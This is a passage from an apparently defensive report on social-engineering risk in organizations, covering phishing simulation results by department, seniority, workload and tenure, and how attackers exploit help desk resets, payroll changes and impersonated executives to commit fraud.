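In an older and much larger experiment, Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021) sent eight simulated phishing emails to each of 14,733 employees of a logistics, finance and transport company over 15 months. *Phishing in Organizations* compares the results by how employees used computers at work. Branch staff who mostly used a single sales program clicked most often and also took the most dangerous actions, such as entering a password. Office workers who used computers all day did no better than staff who rarely used one.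 Ranking jobs by screen time would therefore have missed the branch staff. Lain and colleagues suggest that staff who rarely use email may be more suspicious of it, while branch staff have to deal with it for their job.

Seniority seems to help a little, but this too depends on the lure. In October 2017 a multinational financial company sent its 56,000 employees one of five versions of an email about a restaurant discount, and 12% clicked. Managers clicked less than other staff on most versions. On the version that relied only on how many colleagues had already accepted the offer, the difference was too small to be significant.

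A difference between jobs can also have a cause unrelated to the work. *MORPHEUS* cites evidence that people with little experience in an organization are more susceptible, and at the financial company, employees in their first year clicked more than anyone else. A department that has just hired half its staff may therefore have a high click rate because so many of them are new, and the rate could fall within a year without any training. Conversely, a difference between other groups can be due to their jobs. At the company Lain and colleagues studied, women seemed more susceptible than men until the researchers took into account that most branch staff were women.

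### Lures that suit one job

Pfister, Apruzzese and Pekaric (2025), in *Department-Specific Security Awareness Campaigns*, interviewed 16 employees of a multinational company and surveyed 93 HR and accounting staff at nine organizations. HR staff described job applications containing malware and messages from people posing as executives, while accounting staff described invoice fraud, stolen logins and ransomware. These reports don't show how often each threat occurs or succeeds, but they do show why one test email can't measure both departments. Opening a stranger's job application is part of an HR officer's job, but a machine operator has no reason to open the same email.

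Few simulations account for job function. Pfister and colleagues reviewed 29 studies of security awareness, and only five explicitly mentioned tailoring by role or department. None of the studies that looked at departments at all mentioned HR, accounting or finance by name.

The F-Secure simulation suggests that the subject of an email can matter even when it isn't aimed at a particular job. According to IT-Online, 22% of recipients clicked on an HR announcement about vacation time and 16% on a request for help with an invoice. ITPro reported that the choice of email made no difference, which is hard to reconcile with those figures. Click rates at the four companies in Pavlica's study ranged from 13% to 57%, but each company received a different email. For example, the music company got a concert invitation and the logistics company an instruction to install new remote-access software. There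 is therefore no way to tell whether the staff or the emails caused the difference.

A security team therefore needs two kinds of simulation. To compare how careful departments are, it should send them the same varied set of emails at random, as the hospital did in January. To estimate the probability of complying for the loss formula, it should use the lures that attackers send to people in each job, such as a changed invoice for accounts staff. The second kind is more useful, but it reveals little about which department is more careful, because the emails differ.

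### How many clicks become compromises

Click rates are the easiest result to collect, but they overstate the damage by an amount that varies between studies. In the hospital's January simulation, 85% of the people who clicked then used the fake login page. At the company Lain and colleagues studied, 73% of clicks led to a dangerous action. In Pavlica's simulation, 54% of those who clicked entered their login details, and in the Braun campaigns that asked for data, 43% of those who clicked submitted some. THE Journal's *Report Emphasizes Importance of Building a Security Culture* (2026) gives figures from the security company Fortra for 14 million recipients. Of these, 5.42% clicked and 1.99% submitted a password, which is 37% of those who clicked. On this evidence, a click rate of 10% could mean that about 4% to 8.5% of recipients compromised their accounts.

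Ranking jobs by clicks and by submissions can give different orders, because the share of clickers who go on to submit data can differ by job. In the hospital's January simulation, that share was 84% to 88% in all four groups, so clicks and logins put the groups in the same order. In the Braun campaigns that asked for data, 49% of the production and operations staff who clicked submitted something, against 38% in finance and administration. As a result, finance and administration ranked higher on clicks, but production and operations ranked higher on submissions.

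Researchers disagree about whether a click alone does harm. Tolsdorf and colleagues consider the risk negligible on modern, well-managed systems. Braun and colleagues still advise against clicking, because companies often install software updates late and attackers sometimes know of flaws that have no fix yet. A company that keeps its software up to date can reasonably use the login interaction rate, though that rate is somewhat too high because nobody at the hospital checked whether the passwords were real.

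Neither measure fits some jobs. A fake job application can do harm when someone opens the file, and a fraudulent invoice does harm when someone pays it, which an accounts clerk can do without clicking on anything. A low click rate in accounting is therefore weak evidence that the department would stop a fraudulent payment.

### The chance that at least one person complies

An attacker often needs only one person to comply, as in the earlier case of the three calls from fake IT support. The same calculation works for any number of recipients.

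Let p be the probability that one recipient complies, so that the probability of refusing is 1 − p. If n recipients decide independently, the probability that all of them refuse is 1 − p multiplied by itself n times, or (1 − p)^n. In every other case someone complies, so:

chance that at least one complies = 1 − (1 − p)^n

Tolsdorf and colleagues applied this formula to the first 12 hours after an email arrived, when a recipient had a 6.5% chance of using the fake login page. They report that emailing just 45 accounts, or 0.64% of the hospital's total, gives a 95% chance of at least one login (1 − 0.935^45 ≈ 0.951).

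An attacker who can wait needs even fewer emails. Over the whole January simulation, 26% of recipients used the login page, and at that rate ten emails give a 95% chance of at least one success. These rates are high partly because the hospital let the emails past its filters, and the researchers regard their estimates as an upper bound. For other organizations, when p is small, the number of emails needed for a 95% chance is about 3 divided by p. At Fortra's password submission rate of 2%, that is 150 emails, which would cost the attacker $4.50 to tailor at Braunschweig's three cents each.

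The formula assumes that recipients decide independently, which is rarely quite true. Colleagues warn each other, and a security team that receives one report can delete the remaining copies. The recipients also share a lure, so a bad one lowers the chance of success with all of them. Suppose that half of an attacker's lures work on 12% of people and the other half on only 1%. The average is still 6.5%, but an attacker who sends a single lure to 45 people has only a 68% chance of at least one success, because half the time that lure is one that works on 1% of people.

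AI weakens this protection. If the attacker writes a separate email to each of the 45 people, mixing good and bad lures, the chance rises back to 95%, even though no single email is more convincing. Separately written emails are also harder to find and delete after the first report because they don't share the same text. The formula is therefore likely to fit AI-written campaigns better than older ones that sent everyone the same message.

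### Why protecting the worst department is not enough

At the hospital in January, nursing staff had the highest login interaction rate, and administration and IT had the lowest. An attacker would have needed to send nine emails to nursing staff for a 95% chance of at least one login, compared with twelve to administration and IT. The difference is statistically significant, but having to send three more emails wouldn't deter an attacker.

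If the hospital had responded by making its nursing staff immune to phishing, which no training can do, about 57% of the logins would have remained, because nursing staff accounted for about 783 of the roughly 1,840 people who used the fake login page. An attacker who sent 45 emails to randomly chosen staff would still have had a 99.9% chance of at least one login. The hospital would also have protected the wrong group for the different lure used in May.

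Extra training for the most susceptible group makes more sense against fraudulent payments, where fewer successes mean less money lost. Halving the rate among nursing staff would have cut the hospital's total logins by about 21%, but would hardly have changed the chances of an attacker who needs only one login to reach a shared patient database.

Small departments are also a problem because one of them will usually look bad by chance. In a company with 20 departments of 25 people, where every employee has the same 10% chance of clicking, a given department has about a 10% chance of showing a click rate of 20% or more. The same at-least-one formula gives an 87% chance that at least one of the 20 will do so. The company would then train a department that is no different from the others, see its rate fall back toward 10% in the next simulation, and conclude that the training had worked.

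Singling out the individuals who click doesn't solve the problem either. In the experiment by Lain and colleagues, 5.7% of the emails led to a click, but 32% of employees clicked at least once in 15 months. If everyone had been equally likely to click on each of the eight emails, the expected share would have been 37%, so clicks were only slightly more concentrated than they would be by chance. Some people clicked repeatedly, one of them on six of the eight emails, but about half of all clicks came from people who clicked only once, and a list of repeat clickers would have missed them. Two thirds of the participants saw warnings on the emails, and without those the share who clicked at least once would presumably have been higher.

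Jobs also differ much less in how susceptible people are to phishing than in how much damage a mistake can do. The largest measured gap between departments was in the Braun campaigns that did not ask for data, where sales and marketing staff clicked about 3.5 times as often as finance and administration staff. Most of the other gaps are about twofold or less. In the earlier invented example, by contrast, a mistake by the accounts clerk cost 2,300 times as much as one by the warehouse worker.

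Finance and administration had the lowest overall click rate in the Braun study, so a company that ranked departments by click rate would protect them last. Yet 3.6% of them submitted data when a page asked for it. At that rate, an attacker who emails each member of a ten-person finance team once has about a 30% chance of getting at least one password. Four rounds of equally convincing emails raise the chance to 77%.

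## Allow for authority, workload and time in the job

Those calculations use the same probability of complying for everyone in a team on every day of the year. In practice, the probability may depend on who seems to be asking, how busy the employee is and how long they have worked there. A manager can change some of these influences, but others come with the job.

### Requests that seem to come from above

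Authority could matter because employees may defer to a message that appears to come from a superior, and because senior people may handle suspicious messages differently from everyone else.

*Exploring Susceptibility to Phishing in the Workplace* (Williams, Hinds and Joinson, 2018) reports the largest field study of deference. The researchers rated nine simulated spear phishing emails, sent to 62,000 employees over six weeks, for signs of authority and urgency. Employees were more likely to click when an email contained authority cues. But nine emails is a small sample, even with so many recipients, and the emails with authority cues may also have had more believable subjects. The ratings can't separate the two effects. The researchers also held six focus groups at a second organization to ask what else at work makes people susceptible, a method that can suggest causes but can't measure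 their effects.

The multinational financial company that sent its staff a restaurant offer made a cleaner comparison because it randomly assigned the versions of the email. In one version, a "Chief Officer" called the offer an organizational priority and expected staff to take part. That version had a click rate of 12.0%, compared with 7.8% for one that stressed limited places and 14.6% for one that mentioned how many colleagues had accepted. Adding the officer's title and expectations to the message about colleagues left the rate almost unchanged, at about 14.3%. This was a weak test of obedience, though, because a cheap dinner is an unusual thing for an executive to tell staff to accept.

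At the German university hospital, Tolsdorf and colleagues varied two cues of authority. An internal sender address made no measurable difference. A formal closing with genuine contact details and the hospital's legal notice raised the login interaction rate by 2.9 percentage points overall, and by 7.4 points among "other" staff, such as technicians and kitchen workers. These cues made the email look official, but not like an order from the recipient's boss.

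None of these experiments reproduced the New York case, where the supposed chief executive wanted a confidential payment and the employee may have feared the consequences of refusing. Authority could have a much larger effect there than the few points measured at the hospital.

Some jobs, such as executive assistant, require carrying out a superior's instructions, and no manager can change that. The company can still decide whether its chief executive ever requests payments by phone, and how executives react when an employee insists on a call-back check. If executives often skip the procedure, an impostor who does the same will seem normal.

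### Executives as victims

In *Human factors in phishing*, Öner, Çetin and Savaş (2025) followed 8,102 employees of a large European financial organization who received unannounced phishing emails every month for two years. They recorded who clicked and who reported the emails, then used regression, a statistical method for separating overlapping influences, to relate both responses to age, gender, education, department type, tenure and job level. Older employees were more susceptible than younger ones, and men were less susceptible than women. They recommend tailoring training to departments as well as to demographic groups.

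Their main finding on seniority was that higher-level employees often failed to report phishing emails. An executive who deletes such an email without reporting it avoids being phished, but the security team doesn't learn about the attack and can't warn anyone else.

Failure to report matters most when an attacker writes only to senior people. At the multinational, 21.7% of all staff reported the restaurant email. If ten recipients each have that chance of reporting, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does is 91%. If directors reported half as often, a figure chosen only for illustration, the chance would fall to 68%, and the security team would hear nothing about nearly a third of such attacks.

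The multinational's results were the opposite, with managers more likely than other staff to report every version of the email. The two companies' results may differ because they cover different people. The multinational counted anyone with at least one direct report as a manager. That was 15% of the staff, or more than 8,000 people, most of whom must have been far below executive level. Reporting may also decline when the emails arrive every month for two years instead of once. A company can find out which pattern applies to its own staff by breaking down its email reports by job level.

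Neither study shows that seniority causes the difference. Careful people may be more likely to win promotion, and senior staff have usually had more years of training. A regression can allow only for factors the researchers recorded.

Executives are also hard to study because there are few of them. If two of a company's 20 executives click on a test email, the measured rate is 10%, but the true rate could be from about 3% to 30%. If an assistant reads an executive's mail, the test measures the assistant's response instead of the executive's.

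Direct evidence that executives fall for social engineering therefore comes mainly from cases like the fake IT support calls and the New York fraud. These cases show that some executives comply, but not that they comply more often than other people.

An executive's exemptions from security rules may matter more than their judgment. If the IT department has excused a director from a strict login rule because it was inconvenient while traveling, the same mistake is more likely to compromise the director's account. A phishing simulation would not reveal the exemption, but a list of exceptions from the account system would, and removing an exemption is easier than changing a habit.

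### Workload

*Why Employees (Still) Click on Phishing Links* (Jalali, Bruckes and colleagues, 2020) compared hospital employees' stated intentions with their behavior. A security company sent simulated phishing emails to staff at three hospital networks in the eastern United States. About six weeks later, the hospitals sent a survey with one web link for people who had clicked and another for people who hadn't, so the researchers could match answers to behavior without knowing names. The analysis covers 397 people from two of the networks, 12.8% of those invited at the two.

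Employees' intention to follow security policy had no significant relationship with whether they had clicked. But the average answer was 6.69 on a scale from 1 to 7, and a question that almost everyone answers the same way can't separate people who click from those who don't. The result is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that good intentions make no difference.

Of all the factors in the survey, only workload was significantly related to clicking. The researchers measured it by asking how often people felt rushed or pressured and whether the amount of work affected its quality. The standardized effect was 0.16, which is small. As a rough conversion, consider an employee with an average workload who would click on 10% of phishing emails. A colleague whose workload score was one standard deviation higher, about 0.7 points on the five-point scale, would click on about 13%. (The conversion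 allows for the fact that the hospitals invited about twice as many clickers as non-clickers.)

Tolsdorf and colleagues cite this study as showing that workload was the strongest predictor of susceptibility. Workload was the strongest of the factors in the survey, but all of them together explained only 4.4% of the variation in clicking.

The effect may not be causal either. The survey came after the click, so people who knew they had failed the test may have blamed it on being busy. The six-week gap was meant to keep the click from influencing the answers, but it also means people described their workload weeks after the email arrived. On the other hand, the busiest employees were probably the least likely to fill in the survey, which could have hidden a larger effect.

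Jalali and colleagues advise hospitals to manage workload better, for instance by sending fewer internal emails. Their own data give little support to that example, since the number of emails a person received each day had no significant relationship with clicking. Having a clinical job had no significant relationship with clicking overall either, although it did in one of the two networks. These results fit the view that workload varies mostly within a job and that managers can therefore change it.

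*Profiling User Vulnerability to Phishing Through Psychological and Behavioral Factors* (2026) found that people who had worked more hours before taking a test were slightly better at recognizing phishing emails (a correlation of 0.16). This seems to contradict the idea that tired people make more mistakes. But the hours ranged from zero to ten, the participants' average age was 31, and some of those who had worked no hours may have been students or people without an office job. More years of job experience also went with better recognition (a correlation of 0.24), so hours worked may have measured how used people were to office email rather than how tired they were.

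Hable et al. (2024), in *Contextual Influences on Phishing Susceptibility*, point out that most research looks at the phishing email or at the recipient's personality and thinking. A convincing test of workload would vary it, for example by sending the same email to randomly chosen accounts staff either in the last week of the quarter or in a quiet week.

### Morning emails at the hospital

The simulation at the German hospital came closer to such a test. Tolsdorf and colleagues sent emails on a Monday or a Friday, in the morning or the afternoon, because they expected workload and attention to vary between those times. Morning emails had a login interaction rate 5.6 percentage points higher than afternoon emails, and the difference among medical staff was 13.5 points.

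Half of the emails went out in the morning, so each group's average rate and the size of the effect give an estimate for each time of day:

| Staff group | Morning emails | Afternoon emails |
|---|---|---|
| Medical | about 33% | about 19% |
| Nursing and functional | about 29% | about 29% |
| Other | about 29% | about 19% |
| Administration and IT | about 24% | about 22% |

Medical staff would have looked the most susceptible if the hospital had sent all its emails in the morning, but would have tied for the least susceptible, well below nursing staff, if it had sent them all in the afternoon. A company that sends every simulation at the same time of day could therefore rank its departments incorrectly.

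Because assignment was random, the sending time, or something that went with it, probably caused the difference. This doesn't show that workload was the cause, because nobody measured how busy the staff were. Doctors may clear their inboxes in the morning and overlook what arrives later.

The time an email is sent is also a poor guide to when someone falls for it. Many people responded on the next working day, so logins from the Monday emails peaked again after 24 hours and those from the Friday emails after 72. Friday emails had a rate 2.7 points higher overall and 6.0 points higher among nursing staff. This is weak evidence of end-of-week fatigue, because some of those people used the fake login page on Monday, after a weekend off.

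The experiment's design is another reason for caution, because the team tested ten features, including timing, with only 12 emails. This is an efficient way to find features that matter, but it can't test every combination. Part of the apparent effect of sending emails in the morning could come from two other features that worked well together.

Urgent wording tries to create time pressure. It raised the login interaction rate by 2.9 points overall and by 7.8 points among medical staff, with no clear effect on any other group. Adding "ACHTUNG" (caution) and "WICHTIG" (important) had no clear effect on any group, so a demand for quick action seems to work differently from a loud warning. Medical staff may be more easily hurried because they are busy, in which case better staffing would help. Or it may be because urgent messages in their work are usually genuine. The susceptibility would then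 come from the job itself, and the hospital would do better to make sure that its real IT messages never demand an immediate login.

Tolsdorf and colleagues also cite a study of six US hospitals in which click rates were lower in spring and summer than in fall, and they attribute the difference to seasonal workload. Like time of day, season is an imperfect measure of workload because other things change with it, such as the number of new employees.

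### New, long-serving and temporary staff

*Human cyber risk in the onboarding process* (Atas and Sevimli Deniz, 2026) reports that in phishing simulations at 237 organizations, 71% of employees in their first 90 days were susceptible, compared with 49% of longer-serving staff. Both figures are far above the click rates in most other simulations, so they probably measure something broader than the response to one email. The ratio is more useful, with new hires about 1.45 times as likely to be susceptible.

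At that ratio, a department where half the staff are new would have an average rate about 22% higher than one with no new staff, for example 12.2% instead of 10%. Staff turnover could therefore reverse a close ranking, but it couldn't produce the threefold gaps between some departments.

The high click rate among first-year staff at the multinational fits this result. People there with up to five years of service also clicked more and reported less than their colleagues. Employees with more than ten years of service clicked least, but those with five to ten years reported most. *Psychological manipulation*, an article from CREST, a British research center on security threats, describes an email experiment in which young employees with only a few years of service were the most vulnerable.

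Other findings conflict with these. *MORPHEUS* cites a study in which people with 12 or more years of service were at greater risk. Öner and colleagues found older employees more susceptible, but older people in the *Profiling* study recognized phishing better.

Part of the conflict may come from confusing age with tenure. Older employees have usually worked at the company longer. If age raises susceptibility and experience of the company lowers it, the result of a study that records only one of them will depend on its mix of staff. Recognizing phishing in a test also differs from noticing it while working.

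Long service may also look more protective than it is. Someone who has worked at a company for ten years has seen many of its phishing simulations and may recognize their style without being any better at spotting a real attack. New employees often start in jobs with high turnover, so their risk may come from those jobs rather than from being new. Following the same people through their first few years would help separate these explanations.

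If unfamiliarity is the main cause, employees in any job are at higher risk while they are new. They don't yet know what a normal request from the IT department looks like, and they receive many genuine ones to set up accounts and passwords. The company can wait a few months before letting them release payments or access the whole customer database.

A single training session at the start is unlikely to be enough. In one experiment that CREST describes, 37% of employees who had received an information campaign handed over their office keys, compared with 59% of those who hadn't. The improvement disappeared when more time passed between the campaign and the attack. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025), which followed more than 1,300 employees at 20 organizations for a year, found measurable swings in awareness as staff left and new people joined.

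The evidence on temporary workers is thinner. *MORPHEUS* found that adjuncts were more susceptible than full-time staff, but this may only be because they were newer or had missed the training. A company can test whether newness explains the difference by comparing temporary and permanent employees with the same length of service in the same job. If the difference remains, the company should check whether temporary staff get the same training and know whom to ask about a strange request.

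### Absent colleagues

Suppose the accounts clerk in the earlier invented example, who complies with one fraudulent request in fifty, is both new and unusually busy. Multiplying the 2% by 1.45 for being new and by about 1.4 for the workload gives roughly 4%, which doubles the expected loss per attempt from $23,000 to $46,000. This estimate is generous because it assumes that both effects are causal, that they don't overlap, and that findings about phishing emails also apply to payment requests.

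In the same example, the bank or a colleague stopped three of every four fraudulent payments. Suppose the colleague stopped all of those and the bank none, and that the colleague is away for two weeks while the company lets the clerk release payments alone. Every fraudulent payment then goes through, and the expected loss per attempt rises to $92,000, even if the clerk is experienced and has plenty of time. A finance manager planning for the holidays should therefore find a substitute for the colleague before worrying about the clerk's workload.

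## Find who can reset accounts or release money

The colleague's absence mattered in that example because it let the clerk complete a payment alone. For each job, a company can list the actions an attacker could persuade one employee to do alone. The first ones to look at are restoring access to accounts and sending money.

The company can start by using its account and payment systems to list everyone who can reset a password, register a login device, change bank details or release a transfer. It should then ask a few people who do each task how they would handle an ordinary request on a busy afternoon. Their answers may reveal practices that software permissions don't show, such as a supervisor approving payments without opening them. The list should also include arrangements for nights, holidays and emergencies, because they often let one person do what normally takes two.

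A first draft might look like this:

| Action | Who can often complete it | What an attacker gains | Who else might stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reset a password or register a new login device | Help desk staff, including contractors | The account the attacker asked for | Often nobody |
| Read out a login code or approve a login | Any employee | That employee's account | Often nobody |
| Change where a salary goes | Payroll staff, or the employee on a self-service page | That person's pay until someone notices | The employee, on payday |
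| Change a supplier's bank details | Accounts or purchasing staff | Later payments to that supplier | Whoever approves the next invoice, though the invoice is genuine |
| Release a transfer | Finance staff, up to a limit | The money | A second approver or the bank |

A reset can give an attacker more access than the other actions because the attacker chooses the account. Suppose a company has 1,000 accounts, ten of which can release payments. A password phished from a random employee has a 1% chance of belonging to one of those ten, but an attacker who persuades a help desk agent to reset an account can ask for one of them. The agent can therefore give an attacker as much access as the most powerful account the desk can reset, even if the agent's own login opens little more than a ticket queue.

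Resets can also defeat controls elsewhere on the list. Suppose a transfer needs approval from two people, and the same help desk can reset both their accounts. A deceived clerk still can't send the money alone, but an attacker who takes over both accounts can give both approvals. If one call in ten succeeds, and failed calls don't make the help desk staff more suspicious, taking over both accounts requires 20 calls on average.

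### How a reset undoes a strong login

A well-protected account requires a password and a second proof of identity from an authenticator, such as a phone app or a hardware key. Employees lose phones and keys, so every company needs a way to let them back in. If a help desk agent can replace a lost key over the phone, the account is only as secure as the agent's check of the caller's identity.

*Help desks targeted in social engineering campaign targeting HR applications* (Diallo, 2025) describes a group that has exploited IT help desks since August 2025. Diallo works for Okta, which sells login software. The callers pose as employees, ask for a password reset, and then add their own authenticator to the account, which lets them pass both login checks. They then open the payroll system and change the bank account that receives the employee's salary.

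The authenticators they added included text messages and voice calls, which are weaker than a hardware key. *Attack on the helpdesk*, an article from New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre, also describes callers who get a help desk to switch an account to a weaker method. A company that gives everyone hardware keys can lose the benefit if its help desk is still allowed to register a phone number instead.

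The costliest well-documented example is probably the 2023 breach at Clorox, an American maker of household products. Clorox had hired the IT services company Cognizant to run its help desk, and sued it in 2025. According to the complaint, which quotes recorded calls, Cognizant's agents reset an employee's password and authenticator without checking who was calling, although Clorox had given them a procedure for this. The caller then used the same method to get into an IT security employee's account. Clorox put its losses at about $380 million. Cognizant replied that Clorox had hired it only for a narrow help desk service, and that it had performed this service reasonably. The complaint is one side's account, but the case shows why the list has to include contractors, because the agents who could reset Clorox's accounts worked for Cognizant.

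In the payroll case that Unit 42 investigated, the attacker got past the agents' identity questions. Unit 42 points out that much of the information needed to answer such questions is available on social media. Asking a caller for a job title or a manager's name therefore does very little to verify their identity.

That attacker also tried to add an outside email address as a login method for a service account, which is an account used by software rather than a person. Unit 42 thinks the attacker wanted lasting access. An intruder in such an account would be hard to notice, because no employee would be locked out or miss a salary payment.

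The damage was limited to three employee accounts, and the company reversed the payroll changes. Unit 42 attributes the small loss to the company's quick response and to the attacker wanting money instead of deeper access. The second reason explains the small loss better, because the suspicious changes went back weeks, which is hard to reconcile with a quick response. The same resets might have done far more damage if the attacker had wanted customer records.

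### Why a help desk agent skips the check

Most people who call a help desk really are locked out, and the agent's job is to get them working again. Attackers exploit this by claiming to be in a hurry, warning that the boss will be angry, or playing the sound of a crying baby, according to NCSC New Zealand. The agency says callers have used similar techniques to get into a number of New Zealand organizations. It also recommends telling agents what to do when a caller can't prove their identity. Without such a rule, the agent has to choose between turning away a colleague in trouble and bending the procedure.

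The way companies measure agents can make this worse. In the Google Cloud post *How to stop AI voice clones from bypassing your security perimeter*, McWalters (2026) argues that targets for average handle time (the length of a typical call) lead agents to put speed ahead of identity checks.

The agent's interest can differ widely from the company's. Suppose, for illustration, that a proper check adds two minutes to a call and one reset request in 10,000 is fraudulent. The desk then spends about 333 hours on checks for each fraudulent request. At $30 an hour, that costs $10,000, which is a small sum if a bad reset could cost millions. But an agent who handles 20 resets a day gets a fraudulent request only once in 500 working days on average, and on the other days the check just makes the agent look slow.

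McWalters offers no data comparing desks with and without speed targets, so the effect is plausible but unmeasured. A company that records its calls could test for it by comparing how often agents skip the check in the busiest and quietest hours.

McWalters also cites *M-Trends 2026*, the annual report of Google's incident response business, Mandiant. It found that voice phishing accounted for 23% of security incidents involving cloud services, such as online email and file storage. That makes the telephone a major way for attackers to get in, but the figure doesn't separate calls to help desks from calls to other employees, or cloned voices from ordinary ones. It also doesn't measure how likely a call is to succeed.

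According to the post, when one attacker breaks in and hands the access to another, the median delay before the handoff has fallen from eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds. A supervisor who reviews resets every evening would usually be too late to prevent the handoff.

McWalters says that attackers build deepfakes of executives from their speeches and earnings calls and use them on help desks. McWalters attributes this to Google's research and Mandiant's investigations but describes no particular case. A cloned voice helps mainly when the agent knows the executive's voice. Agents also find it harder to keep an executive waiting, and an executive's account is likely to give more access. The company should therefore keep a separate list of the agents who can reset executives' accounts.

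Diallo recommends taking away front-line agents' power to reset passwords and authenticators. Agents would instead issue temporary codes that don't work for administrator accounts or other valuable accounts. This would limit what an attacker could gain by persuading an agent, even if agents became no more suspicious.

### Payroll and HR desks

Salary thieves can target different desks. In the campaign Okta reported, attackers deceived the IT help desk and then changed the bank details themselves, so they didn't need to deceive anyone in payroll. In the case Unit 42 reported, the attacker deceived desks including payroll and HR. A company that protects only payroll or only IT could still lose salaries through the other.

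According to Diallo, the group has attacked organizations in education, manufacturing, retail and healthcare, among others. Other groups target the same payroll systems with malicious advertisements or fake login pages rather than calls to a help desk. Diallo doesn't say how many calls the group made or how many succeeded, and never mentions AI.

The loss per account is usually limited to a paycheck or two. If three employees each lose $5,000 before anyone notices, the company is out $15,000, far less than the transfers in the New York case. Payroll would rank low on losses alone, but staff who can be talked into changing a salary account may be able to change other records too. If a caller persuades HR staff to replace an employee's phone number with the attacker's, a later call-back check will reach the attacker. Changes to contact details therefore belong on the list, even though they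 cost the company nothing directly.

### The hedge fund calls of August 2026

In early August 2026, callers tried to get employees at several of the world's largest hedge funds to reveal sensitive information or grant access. *Major Hedge Funds Targeted in Wave of Attempted Cyberattacks* (2026), a Bloomberg report republished by Claims Journal, names Point72, Citadel, Millennium and Two Sigma, and says the attackers also targeted several private equity firms. No published account gives the employees' jobs.

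There is little evidence about whom the callers impersonated. One unnamed person told the Financial Times that callers at one fund posed as the firm's own support staff and asked for the login details of employees' authenticator apps, as summarized in 金融界's *华尔街大型对冲基金遭遇网络攻击，Point 72和城堡被盯上* (2026). *Attack mot Wall Streets största fonder* (Hannasdotter, 2026) cites a similar account from a Norwegian newspaper, in which the caller claimed to be from IT support and asked for approval codes. Both accounts may come from the same person.

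Two Sigma said it had stopped the attempt and saw no sign that it had affected its data or systems. Point72 told investors that it had been attacked and that early indications were that no client information had been stolen, but it was still reviewing the incident. Citadel and Millennium declined to comment. The early reports do not confirm any theft. They also do not establish whether an employee at one of the funds read out a code, which could have happened without the attacker reaching any client data.

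AI voice cloning is not established either. Bloomberg's unnamed sources said that the attack featured voice phishing, "in which cyber criminals use technology to mimic voices". That phrase could describe these calls or could just be a loose definition of voice phishing, which often uses no such technology. Cohen (2026), in *Point72, Citadel among hedge funds hit by AI vishing attacks*, relies on Bloomberg but states as fact that the hackers used AI voice cloning. Hannasdotter's headline also mentions cloned voices, but the article ends by noting that nobody has said what technology the attackers used. Two Sigma's statement mentions voice phishing but not AI.

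Vinod Paul, a security adviser to hedge funds, told Bloomberg that attackers who could once target 50 organizations can now target 1,000. His estimate covers attacks in general, and his company sells protection against them. A twentyfold rise would still be consistent with the low cost of AI-written emails, and the number of attempts can grow even without voice cloning.

The method has also worked without AI. *Wall Street under cyber siege as major financial firms face attacks* (Sunil, 2026) cites Reuters on how such calls have worked for Scattered Spider, a loose group of young hackers. Google's researchers had reported a similar wave against law firms in June, in which some of the attackers walked into offices posing as IT workers, which requires no voice cloning.

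In the only call anyone has described, the attacker posed as IT and the employee held the code. Phishing-resistant authentication, such as a hardware key, protects against that kind of call, but not against one in which the attacker poses as an employee and persuades the help desk to replace the key. Once a company has given everyone a hardware key, attackers will therefore probably turn from its ordinary staff to its help desk.

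### Payments made on an executive's word

Fraudsters posed as executives by phone well before good voice clones were available. Fox News' *Israel says con men stole millions from global companies*, which does not mention AI, describes suspects who allegedly called European companies, introduced themselves as senior executives and ordered large transfers. Criminals worldwide were thought to have made $1.8 billion from this kind of fraud in two years.

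The best-known deepfake case involved Arup, a British engineering firm, in early 2024. According to the Hong Kong police, a finance employee in the firm's office there received a message, apparently from the chief financial officer in Britain, about a secret transaction. The employee suspected phishing, but then joined a video call in which the chief financial officer and several colleagues were all deepfakes. The employee made 15 transfers totaling about HK$200 million ($25.6 million) and discovered the fraud only after contacting head office.

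Arup needed that same contact with head office before the first transfer. The employee was right to be suspicious at first, but the video call removed that suspicion because it looked like independent confirmation. The 15 transfers averaged about $1.7 million each, and a payment system could also have held back any of them. The police account doesn't mention anyone else who had to approve them.

An attempt at Truecaller, a Swedish company that makes a caller identification app, failed. In early 2025, an employee got a call in what sounded like the chief executive's voice, asking for a quick transfer. Hannasdotter writes that the employee was suspicious, checked whether the call was genuine and paid nothing. Two cases can't show how well checking works in general, but both employees had doubts, and only the one at Truecaller checked before deciding whether to pay.

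The New York prosecution gives more detail about the money than about the people who sent it. The three defendants were still awaiting extradition when the US Department of Justice announced the charges in November 2026. ABC News' *Trio used AI to impersonate corporate execs* (2026) dates the alleged fraud from July 2024 to February 2026 and lists six victims:

| Victim | Alleged loss |
|---|---|
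| Financial technology company, United Kingdom | $11,578,474 |
| Pet food company, Florida | $5,242,747 |
| Hospital system, Missouri | $4,829,580 |
| Mutual fund company, Massachusetts | $4,639,918 |
| Hospital system, California | $2,968,497 |
| Bank, Rhode Island | $2,684,580 |

Three of the six victims are not financial companies, so the danger comes from the power to send money, which almost every organization gives to someone. Bot Mutiny's *Three Men Charged With Using AI to Impersonate CEOs and Lawyers* (2026) points out that the six victims' losses add up to only $31.9 million, about a quarter of the alleged total. There were about 18 other victims if they lost as much on average, and more if prosecutors listed the largest losses.

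The Justice Department gives no job title for anyone who sent money, so they could have been accounting staff or executives. The impersonators posed as each company's chief executive and as lawyers from major international firms. One defendant, Jacob Soall, allegedly posed mainly as British lawyers.

*The Hundred Million Dollar Heist and the Growing Problem of Deepfake Attacks* (Palmer, 2026) notes that the callers may have used deepfakes of the lawyers' voices or simply claimed to be the lawyers. The claim alone would have been enough with an employee who had never spoken to the lawyer. A voice clone would have mattered more for impersonating the chief executive, but according to Bot Mutiny, the release leaves out which tools were used and how the imitation worked.

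The "Lawyer Call" script allegedly included wording to keep employees from discussing the calls with colleagues. Secrecy keeps a colleague from hearing about the request and finding it odd, which is the easiest check a company has. It also weakens dual approval, because the second approver may hear only that the chief executive wants the payment made. That approver has to confirm the request with its supposed source instead of with the employee who passed it on.

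Someone who had heard neither voice might have found the payments unusual. The group had the money sent to accounts in nine countries, including Slovakia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *3 charged in $129 million scheme using AI to impersonate executives* (2026). A rule that holds any first transfer to a new account works even if the employee believes the impersonator.

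Someone posing as a lawyer can also exploit the distance between a parent company and the businesses it owns. In another fraud case, a US Department of Justice complaint describes someone who posed as the general counsel (chief lawyer) of a private equity firm. The impostor used one phone number to contact four of the firm's portfolio companies about a fictitious internal investigation. Staff at such companies may have to take instructions from an owner's lawyer they have never met. The list of people who can prompt a payment therefore has to include owners, outside lawyers and auditors as well as the company's own executives.

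### What incident reports leave out

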